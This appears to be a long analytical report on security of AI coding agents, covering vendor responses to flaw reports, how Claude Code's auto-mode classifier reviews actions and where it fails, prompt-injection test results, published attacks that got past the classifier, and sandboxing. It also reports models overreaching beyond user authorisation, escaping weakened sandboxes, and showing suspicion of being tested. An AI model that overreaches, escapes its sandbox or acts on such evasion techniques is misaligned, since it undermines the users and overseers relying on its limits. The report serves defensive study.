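Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, a comparison of four coding agents published on 7 May 2026, showed that a project's helper programs could start as soon as the developer trusted its folder. Anthropic reviewed the report and declined it. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic held that a developer who accepts the trust dialog consents to the project's whole configuration, and that the trust boundary is working as designed whatever runs afterwards.

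Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but objects to the dialog's wording. Before version 2.1, the dialog warned that a project could run code through these helpers and let the user trust the folder with the helpers switched off. The newer dialog asks, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and says that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files in the folder. It doesn't mention the helpers and no longer offers the option to switch them off.

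Adversa AI also accuses Anthropic of inconsistency. When a project's settings would switch off permission prompts, Claude Code displays a separate red warning with exit as the default answer. The helpers got no such warning, although Adversa AI considers them more dangerous. Anthropic replied that the two settings work on different surfaces, and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence on one of them. That explains the difference, but it doesn't answer the complaint that users see a strong warning about one risk and none about the other.

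Adversa AI tested the other three makers' tools only after hearing back from Anthropic, and then decided that reporting to individual companies made little sense when they all shared the same convention. It is therefore unknown how those three would have responded, and Anthropic's refusal is the only vendor response to TrustFall on record. Anthropic did not answer Help Net Security's request for comment.

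### The responses to GhostApproval

Wiz allows a better comparison because it reported GhostApproval to all six makers. It had found that their tools could change a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer while appearing to edit an ordinary file in the project. By the time Wiz published on 8 July 2026, the responses were as follows:

| Product | Wiz's report | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14 February | Anthropic disputed it the next day |
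| Augment | 12 and 14 February | Augment acknowledged it on 24 February but had not released a fix |
| Google Antigravity | 26 February | Google released a fix on 22 May |
| Cursor | 27 February | Cursor released a fix on 5 June |
| Windsurf | 2 March | Its maker, Cognition, acknowledged it on 23 June but had not released a fix |
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | Amazon released a fix on 27 May |

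Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reports that three of the six vendors fixed the flaw, two were silent and one disputed it. Wiz writes that the majority chose to treat it as a vulnerability and fix it, though three is only half.

Some of the six cases resemble Claude Code's more than others. Amazon's tool changed the file first and offered to undo the change afterwards, so it would have failed even a test based only on consent. Cursor and Antigravity are closer to Claude Code, because both asked the developer first but named the wrong file. Their makers fixed the problem, and Cursor gave it a CVE number, so two companies in nearly the same position as Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion.

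Anthropic's later reply makes its position harder to summarise. Wiz had noticed that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 on warned users before such edits, and said Anthropic had declined to comment on whether Wiz's report was the reason. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that this refusal had been an automatic reply from its system for sorting reports. It said the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report, after an internal security review.

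The dates support Anthropic's claim that Wiz did not lead it to add the warning. However, Wiz lists the version it tested as 2.1.42, which is later than 2.1.32, and describes a prompt that gave only the harmless file name. The first version of the warning may have missed Wiz's case, or one of the companies may have got a version number wrong. Wiz published Anthropic's reply without explaining the mismatch.

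If Anthropic's dates are right, it had already built a warning against this kind of attack when it told Wiz that the attack was outside its threat model. Anthropic evidently uses the threat model to decide what to call a vulnerability, not what to improve. Companies use CVE entries to find outdated software on their machines, so anyone who doesn't update automatically is more likely to miss an improvement that has no entry.

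### Whether accepting a dialog amounts to consent

The main objection to Anthropic's position is that people can consent only to what they have been able to understand. Wiz argues that a developer who approves an edit to one file, when the tool is about to change another, has not really consented to the change. In Wiz's test, Claude's reasoning had identified the file as a link to another file, but the approval prompt didn't show this to the developer.

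Adversa AI makes a broader version of the objection. It argues that a reasonable user asked to trust a folder will think about the code inside it and won't realise they are also allowing programs to read SSH keys and files from other projects.

Wiz's version is much the stronger of the two. A prompt that gives the wrong file name misleads the developer about the one thing they are deciding, and reading it carefully would not help. The dialog in TrustFall was vague but not false, since it stated that Claude Code could execute files. But it didn't state that some of this would happen without another prompt, which is the omission Anthropic had agreed to correct in 2025. By the standard of its own advisory, Anthropic should probably have accepted that part of Adversa AI's report.

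Anthropic's defenders reasonably reply that no dialog could list everything a project might run, and that a list of helpers would cover only a small part of the risk. Most developers can at least answer a question about where the project came from. Adversa AI itself says that developers click through generic trust prompts dozens of times a week, so it is doubtful that a longer text would change many decisions. Neither Adversa AI nor Wiz tested what users understood, so their claims about informed consent are based only on the dialog's wording.

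This reply works less well for a developer who doesn't yet know whether to trust a project. Claude Code would be convenient for finding out, but Anthropic requires the developer to confirm trust before the session starts. Gemini CLI lets people work in an untrusted folder with restrictions, where it always asks before running a tool. Claude Code's older dialog offered something similar, an option to leave the helpers off. Anthropic could add such a restricted mode without moving its boundary, and letting users postpone the trust decision would make it more meaningful.

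The position also assumes that users can protect themselves. Companies can centrally block a project's helpers from starting automatically, and individual developers can set the same policy on their own machines. But Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that he had rarely seen companies do this and that the settings are hard to understand, especially for people who leave most of the coding to AI. Adversa AI sells security services, so it has an interest in saying this, but the settings are complicated.

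Consent is even harder to identify on servers that build and test software automatically. Claude Code shows no trust dialog there because nobody is present to answer it. The closest thing to consent is the decision of whoever set up the server, who may have made it months before a stranger submitted the code.

### How the argument applies to 0DIN's repository

Anthropic has made no statement on the 0DIN case, but it would probably have declined the report. The harm occurred well after the trust dialog normally appears, and it came from a project the developer had chosen to set up. Mitiga's case is a fairly close precedent because that attack also relied on a malicious package already running on the developer's machine.

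Anthropic might also have had a second reason to decline. At least one version of its bug bounty policy excludes problems with its models' responses, such as jailbreaks. A complaint that Claude was too quick to follow an error message could fall under that exclusion, though a command that runs on someone's computer is more than a response.

The 0DIN case is weaker evidence of a flaw in Claude Code than TrustFall or GhostApproval. The helpers in TrustFall started without any action by Claude, whereas in 0DIN's demonstration Claude ran an ordinary setup command. GhostApproval depended on a prompt that named the wrong file. If Claude Code showed a prompt in 0DIN's demonstration, it would have displayed the real command, so the developer would have had incomplete but not false information. 0DIN proposes showing what the command will run, which would supply the missing information. Anthropic could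 adopt this without admitting to a vulnerability, much as it did when it added the warning about links.

The folder contained the script that fetched and ran the payload. This weakens the objection that consent to a folder's contents can't cover a payload that was never in the folder.

It is less certain that the developer gave the consent that Anthropic's argument depends on. Hall and Engelbrecht leave open whether a trust dialog appeared for this project. If none did, Anthropic could reply that asking an agent to set up a project is itself a decision to trust the project. That reply has some merit, but it differs from the argument Anthropic gave Wiz, which relied on an explicit confirmation.

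The second decision in Anthropic's reply to Wiz is the approval of a specific action, and who makes it depends on the permission setting. A developer who approved the initialisation command, or had switched the prompts off, made a choice that Anthropic can reasonably cite. In auto mode, which has since become the default, Anthropic's classifier determines whether the action runs, so it is hard to hold the developer solely responsible for that decision.

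## The view that an automatic check is safer than human approval

Anthropic lets its classifier decide whether a command may run because it believes most developers were making that decision badly. Someone who works with a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands. Many people start approving them without reading them, a habit Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. On this view, an automatic check that examines every command protects developers better than their own approval does once they have stopped reading the prompts, even though the check is sometimes wrong.

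The March preview of auto mode was at first only for Anthropic's Team plan. Anthropic opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July, two weeks after 0DIN's post and five weeks before the default changed in August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default the following week in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favor auto mode, because it lets Claude work unattended for hours. The company reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Most of the evidence for auto mode's safety comes from Anthropic or firms it hired, though some of Anthropic's published figures are unflattering.

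### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published on 25 March, describes one check on what the agent reads and another on what it does. Before a file, a web page or the output of a command reaches the agent, a program on Anthropic's servers scans the text for attempts to take over the agent. If the program finds a suspicious passage, the agent still receives it, but with a warning to distrust it and return to the user's request.

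The classifier then reviews the agent's proposed actions, with some exceptions. It normally doesn't review file reads, edits to files inside the project, or commands that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as one allowing a particular test command. Auto mode ignores broader rules, such as one allowing any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. Anthropic says 43% of command-line users have rules for interpreters such as Python, and 5% allow every shell command. For those users, auto mode reviews commands that Manual mode would let through.

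Most other actions, including shell commands like the one in 0DIN's demonstration, go to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reviews it again, reasoning step by step, and can overturn the first result.

The classifier must judge what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked Claude to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project). Claude found copies of the branches on a shared server and tried to delete them. Auto mode would block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

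The classifier makes that judgement mainly from the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the results of earlier commands and also removes the agent's explanations, so that they can't sway the classifier towards a bad decision. Including the results and explanations also made the classifier worse at catching real overreach. When Anthropic tried removing the user's messages as well, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

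When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the block. The user can find the action in a list of recent blocks and approve another attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. In March, unattended runs ended at that point because nobody was there to answer a prompt. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such a run now continues without the blocked action. If Anthropic's servers are reviewing a session and return no verdict on an action, Claude Code doesn't run it.

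### How closely people read permission prompts

In August, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it gave in March. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because if nearly all the commands are harmless, someone who reads every prompt carefully will also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve, which is stronger evidence because it suggests they push back when a question seems worth their attention, although a plan also offers more to disagree with than a command to run the tests.

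Anthropic's better evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

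Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed level.

Adding human approval to auto mode would have stopped few additional commands. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those. Combining every tester's refusal with every block would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might well read commands more closely if they saw only the few that an automatic check flagged as doubtful, but the experiment didn't test this.

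The testers had less to lose than a developer at work, because the study's environment contained none of their own code or credentials. They could also reasonably have assumed that the organisers had made it safe. This probably lowered their score, but developers would have to be several times more careful on their own machines to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

The commands are a bigger obstacle to applying this result to 0DIN's repository. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous ones, so the experiment measured whether people and the classifier notice an obvious problem. The initialisation command in 0DIN's demonstration looked ordinary, so neither score measures how a developer or the classifier would have done with it.

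Anthropic also compared real manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. All came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged them for review. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. It found harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

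These are shares of flagged sessions, and the risk in an ordinary session is presumably far lower. The comparison could also mislead. If Anthropic's systems flagged more auto mode sessions for trivial reasons, the share with serious harm would fall even if auto mode had prevented nothing. Auto mode was an optional preview at the time, and the people who chose it may have worked differently or on different projects. The experiment with testers avoids these problems because each command went to both a person and the classifier.

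### Dangerous actions that the classifier missed

Anthropic's March figures come from a less favourable test. The company ran the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions, on 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| Test set | What the figures count | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
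| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The table shows that the fast filter alone would have interrupted about one harmless action in twelve. Many users would probably have switched it off. Adding the slower stage removed almost all of those interruptions, but also let through more than twice as many dangerous actions.

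Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", and it is the most relevant of the three for mistakes in everyday use. It is imprecise, though, because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so in some of them a person had stopped an action the classifier would have allowed.

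In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Asking Claude to tidy up a pull request, for instance, doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic considered auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but wrote that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August experiment found that such careful reviewers are rare, at least among paid testers late in a session.

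Auto mode has changed since March. Its classifier has moved from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 by default. The March post mentions more than twenty blocking rules, and Anthropic now lists more than forty kinds of blocked action. To clear a block, a user generally has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and some blocks stay in place whatever the user writes. Anthropic also gives the classifier more information now, such as whether Claude is about to send code to a public or private destination.

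Some of these changes followed a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then retested it, including on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. Among the withheld attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The miss rate across all attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but that includes the attacks Anthropic had worked from, so the results on the withheld attacks are better evidence of general improvement.

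The August post gives no new figure for the 52 cases. The 17% and the later 11% and 7% each come from a different set of actions, so the decline doesn't necessarily show steady progress. The post also doesn't update the false alarm rate. Without that rate, a higher catch rate is hard to interpret, because a check that blocked everything would catch every attack.

### Tests of planted instructions

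None of the 52 cases of overreach involved an attacker. Claude was trying to help and went too far, and in March Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the classifier for this kind of behaviour and for honest mistakes. Prompt injection is a different problem because an attacker, unlike an agent making a mistake, can study the check and choose wording or circumstances to get past it.

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test auto mode against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, each with instructions planted in material the agent would read, and ran each one ten times in Claude Code. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to an irreversible, harmful action in real use, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

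In this test, the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, which left very little for auto mode to prevent. With permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average, or about two in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models.

The results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are better evidence that an automatic check helps. Its Auto-review mode also uses an automatic reviewer in place of the user. Attacks on Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review on. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published, so the 5.83% figure may already have been out of date.

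Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks were therefore equally unfamiliar to every model in the comparison, which made the ranking fair. But nobody in the test kept revising an attack against Opus 5 in auto mode until it succeeded. Real attackers can do that, because they can install Claude Code themselves and publish only the version of the attack that works.

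The 720 attempts aren't independent pieces of evidence, because they repeat 72 scenarios ten times each, and a scenario that fails once against a model will probably fail again. If each scenario is counted once, a standard 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate runs from zero to about 5%, and that range applies only to similar attacks. Anthropic describes tasks in a browser and tasks whose tools return text, but doesn't mention setting up an unfamiliar repository.

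In other tests, the results varied with the setting and the number of attempts. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 with auto mode on also had a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers had up to 15 attempts, and 2.0% succeeded against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives a starker example. According to VentureBeat, it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was still 57.1%. Those safeguards predated auto mode, so the numbers don't measure it, but they show how far a low success rate for one attempt can understate the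 risk from a persistent attacker.

When Anthropic published its results, Willison (2026) accepted the argument from approval fatigue and wrote that auto mode is a better solution than constantly asking people to approve actions. He was less convinced about prompt injection and asked for more independent confirmation. A month earlier, Cat Wu had told him in a public interview about Claude Code that Anthropic had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

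### Attacks designed with auto mode in mind

Two published findings contradict that statement, one from before the August results and one from after. On 8 July, AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reported a proof of concept in which Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in Auto-review ran an attacker's code while checking somebody else's software for security flaws. In late August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode ran his code in 60% to 80% of attempts after he asked it to summarise a web page.

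According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger tried three variants five times each, so the percentages correspond to three or four successes out of five. The 95% confidence interval for three out of five is about 15% to 95%. Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. Fifteen attempts are too few to give a reliable rate, but at least nine succeeded, which is too many to explain as rare bad luck.

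AI Now's attack worked with Sonnet 5 and Rehberger's with Opus 5, although neither model had failed once in auto mode against the 72 scenarios in the Trajectory Labs test. AI Now used slightly earlier versions of Claude Code (up to 2.1.199) than Trajectory Labs (2.1.205), but the results more likely differ because the researchers built their attacks for the system they were attacking. An attack outside a fixed set of scenarios can have a high success rate even if every attack in the set fails.

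Some of the difference may also come from what each test counted as an attack. Trajectory Labs tested only planted instructions, so its results don't measure resistance to attacks that work without them. In an update to his post on Rehberger's attack, Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that it was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed malicious instructions from the website.

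Rehberger also found that, in a few runs, Claude detected that the machine was compromised and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode's classifier blocked the command.

Rehberger reported his finding to Anthropic, which told him that the behaviour was working as designed. Anthropic also told him, in his paraphrase, that auto mode is a convenience feature that uses a best-effort classifier and is not a security guarantee. This matches the warning in Anthropic's documentation, but Wu had claimed much more in July, and a developer who had read only the August announcement could easily have expected more protection.

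The reply is consistent with the claim that auto mode is safer than human approval. AI Now and Rehberger showed that auto mode can fail, but neither reported how developers answering permission prompts would have responded to the same attack. Judging by Anthropic's experiment, many would have approved each step. The findings weaken any argument that auto mode makes it safe to use an agent on material from strangers, and Rehberger concluded that people should run coding agents in a sandbox.

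Most default installations of Claude Code use much the same classifier, so an attack that succeeds reliably against one may succeed against many others until Anthropic changes the classifier. Human approval varies more, because developers differ in what they notice. But Anthropic can also improve the classifier for everyone at once, as it did after Apollo's pilot.

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI drew a narrower conclusion from AI Now's finding than its researchers did. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he denied that the finding undermines the use of AI for defensive security. He blamed a common setup where one agent reads untrusted material, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as a safeguard. He also pointed out that more advanced models sometimes noticed inconsistencies in the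 attack and ran the code anyway, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

### Newer models and 0DIN's repository

All these tests predate Anthropic's current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic tested what the newer models do on their own initiative by placing them in a deliberately weakened sandbox with more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, did so in 3.1%, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

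That is a large improvement in the kind of overreach behind the 52 cases from March, and it should leave the classifier with fewer dangerous actions to catch. But it doesn't measure resistance to attackers, because an agent that stays within its sandbox can still run a harmful setup command that appears to be part of the job. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

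Nobody appears to have published a test of 0DIN's attack chain under auto mode, with these models or older ones. The original demonstration doesn't show whether auto mode would stop the attack, because Hall and Engelbrecht didn't name their permission setting. A useful test would run the same repository many times in Manual mode and in auto mode, with real developers answering the prompts. It would also include harmless projects with similar setup steps to measure how often each safeguard stops legitimate work.

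## The view that only isolation limits the damage

Simon Willison and Johann Rehberger assume that attackers will sometimes fool a coding agent, whatever its maker does. They would therefore limit what the agent's commands can reach, so that a bad decision does less damage. After his attack on auto mode, Rehberger advised people to run unattended agents in a sandbox, a virtual machine or a container (a walled-off environment that shares the host's operating system). He also recommended restricting network access, monitoring the agents, and keeping home folders, SSH keys and cloud credentials out of their reach. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker.

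The security company Sophos compares this to a change in corporate security about a decade ago, when defenders stopped trying to prevent every infection and began planning for an intruder who was already inside.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published a month before 0DIN's post, makes much the same case. It distinguishes the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. Better models and classifiers make failures less likely, but the potential damage grows as people give agents more access.

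Anthropic also describes an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. The prompt contained routine setup steps and an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped this. 0DIN's case is similar in that running the initialisation command was a reasonable way to do what the developer had asked.

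In an essay that Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger also argues that companies relax their precautions because nothing has gone wrong yet, and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. He borrowed the idea from Diane Vaughan, whose term "normalization of deviance" has been applied to the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

### The lethal trifecta

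The best-known argument for isolation comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warned against giving an agent all of the following at once:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

An agent with all three can read an attacker's text, follow its instructions to retrieve private data, and send that data to the attacker. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails. Willison advised users to avoid the combination because nobody knew how to reliably stop a model from following planted instructions. He was suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he called a failing grade in web security.

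Willison raised a similar objection to Anthropic's August results, noting that auto mode had still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar had joked that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wrote that he would love to believe that, but doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from following a project's own instructions to run a malicious package, which is close to 0DIN's case. He decided to put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

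Hall and Engelbrecht describe coding agents in almost the same way as Willison, though they don't use his term. The private data is environment variables, credentials and local configuration files. The untrusted content includes repositories, documentation and error messages from newly installed packages. The agent can also make network calls once the user has authorised the relevant tools.

0DIN's attack does not match Willison's description exactly. He was mainly describing data theft, but 0DIN's attacker gained control of the whole machine, and Claude did not send any data out itself. The network also mattered more than in a simple theft, because it both delivered the payload and carried the attacker's connection.

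The trifecta still helps to show which protections are practical. A developer who wants to try a stranger's project can't avoid untrusted content, because the project itself is untrusted, but can limit private data and network access. Removing private data reduces what an attacker can take, and restricting the network can prevent the attacker from connecting.

### What each limit protects

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, puts network limits first. Usually, the developer or employer lists the addresses that commands may contact, and any other connection needs approval. This makes it harder to send out stolen files or open a remote shell. The list has to be short to be useful, because permission to contact a site covers everything a program can do there.

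Limits on writing files mainly prevent lasting access. Some files in a developer's home folder run automatically whenever a terminal opens, so an attacker who can change them can return after the agent has finished. The agent's own configuration files need similar protection because they can start programs outside the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends that agents never be able to change those files, even with the user's approval.

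Limits on reading protect SSH keys, saved passwords and other projects. NVIDIA recommends them but doesn't class them as mandatory, perhaps because stolen data is much less useful to an attacker who can't send it anywhere. But if the network limits fail, the read limits determine what the attacker can take.

Keeping credentials out of the environment altogether is safer still. Anthropic points out that a credential can't leak from a sandbox it never entered, whether through an attacker, a careless user or an overeager model. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a real token. A *proxy*, an intermediary program outside the sandbox, then inserts the real token into requests to approved sites.

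Claude Code's web version does something similar for GitHub. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the sandbox holds only a limited credential. A proxy checks each request, for instance to confirm that Claude is pushing only to the agreed branch, and then adds the real GitHub token.

If a task needs a credential inside the environment, one that is short-lived or has narrow permissions limits the damage if it is stolen. A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who tries it the next day, and one that can only read a database can't delete it. NVIDIA suggests starting with no credentials and adding only those the current task needs.

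A disposable machine limits how long a compromise lasts. The developer creates a virtual machine for one task and deletes it afterwards, along with any backdoor. Deleting it also means that credentials and code from earlier projects don't pile up where a later attacker could find them. NVIDIA suggests rebuilding longer-lived virtual machines regularly, such as once a week.

Logs help people find and understand an attack, but they don't prevent it. OpenAI (2026) describes how it combines ordinary security alerts with records from Codex. An alert may show that a program tried to connect somewhere unusual, while the agent's records show what the user had asked for, who approved the command and whether the network rules blocked the connection. Logs are less helpful when an agent sends data to an approved service, because the record shows only a successful, authorised request.

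### The same attack on two machines

If 0DIN's attack succeeds on a developer's laptop with no sandbox, the attacker can run commands as the developer, take the credentials Hall and Engelbrecht list, and set up a way back in.

Most of the damage may occur beyond the laptop. A cloud key could let the attacker read or delete customer data, or rent servers at the employer's expense, depending on its permissions. A GitHub token could expose private source code and, if it permits changes, let the attacker alter software that other people will install. The attacker can also reach files from unrelated projects.

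To clean up, the developer would have to replace every credential on the laptop, because they probably couldn't tell which ones the attacker had copied. Their colleagues would need to check what each credential had been used for, and somebody would have to wipe the laptop. But the developer might not discover the attack, because the only output on the screen reported a successful setup.

Now suppose the developer runs the same project on a disposable virtual machine. The machine holds the project and the agent, but no personal files and no cloud or GitHub credentials. It can contact only the package registry and the service that runs the model.

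Claude reads the notes, installs the packages and runs the initialisation command as before. The script may or may not fetch its text, depending on how the machine handles DNS. If it does, the payload runs and tries to reach the attacker's server, but no shell opens because the server isn't on the list. The network log would record a setup command trying to contact an unknown server, a far better warning than anything the developer saw in 0DIN's version.

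The developer would lose the time spent on the setup and any work that existed only on that machine. An attacker who got a connection would control a nearly empty computer until the developer deleted it. They could misuse its computing power but would find no keys to the employer's systems.

The agent must sign in to the model service, so "no credentials" is not quite achievable without a proxy. In Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, Anthropic gives the virtual machine a single-session token with reduced rights, which can be canceled without affecting the user's main login. Isolation also stops protecting the developer if they decide the project works and copy it to their laptop.

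### Default isolation in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* suggests Claude Code's built-in sandbox for everyday use. It suggests a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper that runs all of Claude Code inside a sandbox for unattended work. A virtual machine gives the strongest separation because it has its own operating system.

The built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's file tools and a project's helper programs run outside it. This gap would not have mattered in 0DIN's demonstration, because the harm came from a shell command.

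If the sandbox had been on, the attack would probably have failed. Sandboxed commands have no direct route to the network, and a DNS lookup normally uses a type of traffic that can't leave the sandbox, so the script would have had no payload to run. This is an inference from Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, not a test result, and it depends on two settings. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox with approval from the developer or the classifier, unless the developer has turned that option off. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, sandboxed commands can contact unlisted sites unless the developer also enforces a strict list.

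OpenAI's Codex has a more restrictive default. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described a sandbox that is already on when a developer first uses Codex. The table compares the two agents on a developer's own machine.

| | Claude Code, October 2026 | Codex, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off | On |
| Files that commands can change | Any the developer can change; with the sandbox on, mainly the project and a temporary folder | The project, except a few protected folders, and temporary folders |
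| Files that commands can read | Any the developer can read; with the sandbox on, still almost the whole computer, including credential files | OpenAI lists no default limit |
| Network access for commands | Unrestricted; with the sandbox on, no sites until the developer or classifier approves them | Off unless the user approves it |
| Windows without a Linux subsystem | No sandbox | Sandbox available |

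Codex blocks network access by default, so it would have had to ask the developer for access before 0DIN's initialisation command could look up the DNS record. The request would have shown the developer that a routine setup step was trying to connect to the internet, which is part of what 0DIN wants agents to reveal. A tired developer might still have approved it, especially after approving network access to install the packages.

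Neither default protects credentials well once a command has network access. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so the sandbox protects only the files and variables named in its settings.

Both companies isolate their cloud versions more strictly. Anthropic runs each session in a virtual machine with a default list of permitted sites. OpenAI runs Codex in a container and, before the agent starts work, removes any secrets the user supplied for setup and turns the network off by default.

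Anthropic's defaults don't fully match its own argument for containment. In May it described auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one", but under its current defaults a developer gets auto mode's classifier without the sandbox. By November it advised that isolation adds protection to unattended auto mode sessions but is essential only when the user bypasses permission prompts.

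Anthropic has also become more cautious in its claims about the sandbox. The May version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* told users that their system would remain secure even if an attacker manipulated Claude. It listed malicious packages and compromised scripts among the dangers the sandbox limits. By October, Anthropic said that the sandbox reduced risk but was not a complete boundary.

### Maintenance, access and sandbox flaws

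Anthropic gave the main practical objection in March, when it introduced auto mode's design. It called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. According to Anthropic's documentation, Docker, a widely used tool for running containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox, and most database software can't connect from it even to an approved server. The usual fix is to exempt the tool from the sandbox, but the tool then runs with the developer's full access, so a developer who keeps adding exemptions may end up with little protection.

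Supporters can reply that isolation also saves work. Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands inside the boundary no longer needed individual approval. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured this, and the figure reflects convenience rather than safety, but it weakens the assumption that isolation always slows developers down. A company can also set the rules once for everybody, as OpenAI does for its staff with central lists of permitted and blocked sites and approval for unfamiliar ones.

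The need for credentials is harder to avoid. An agent that deploys software has to sign in to the cloud service, and one that fixes a bug in a private project needs access to the code. Proxies and narrow tokens reduce the exposure, but an attacker who controls the agent can still misuse whatever access the task requires.

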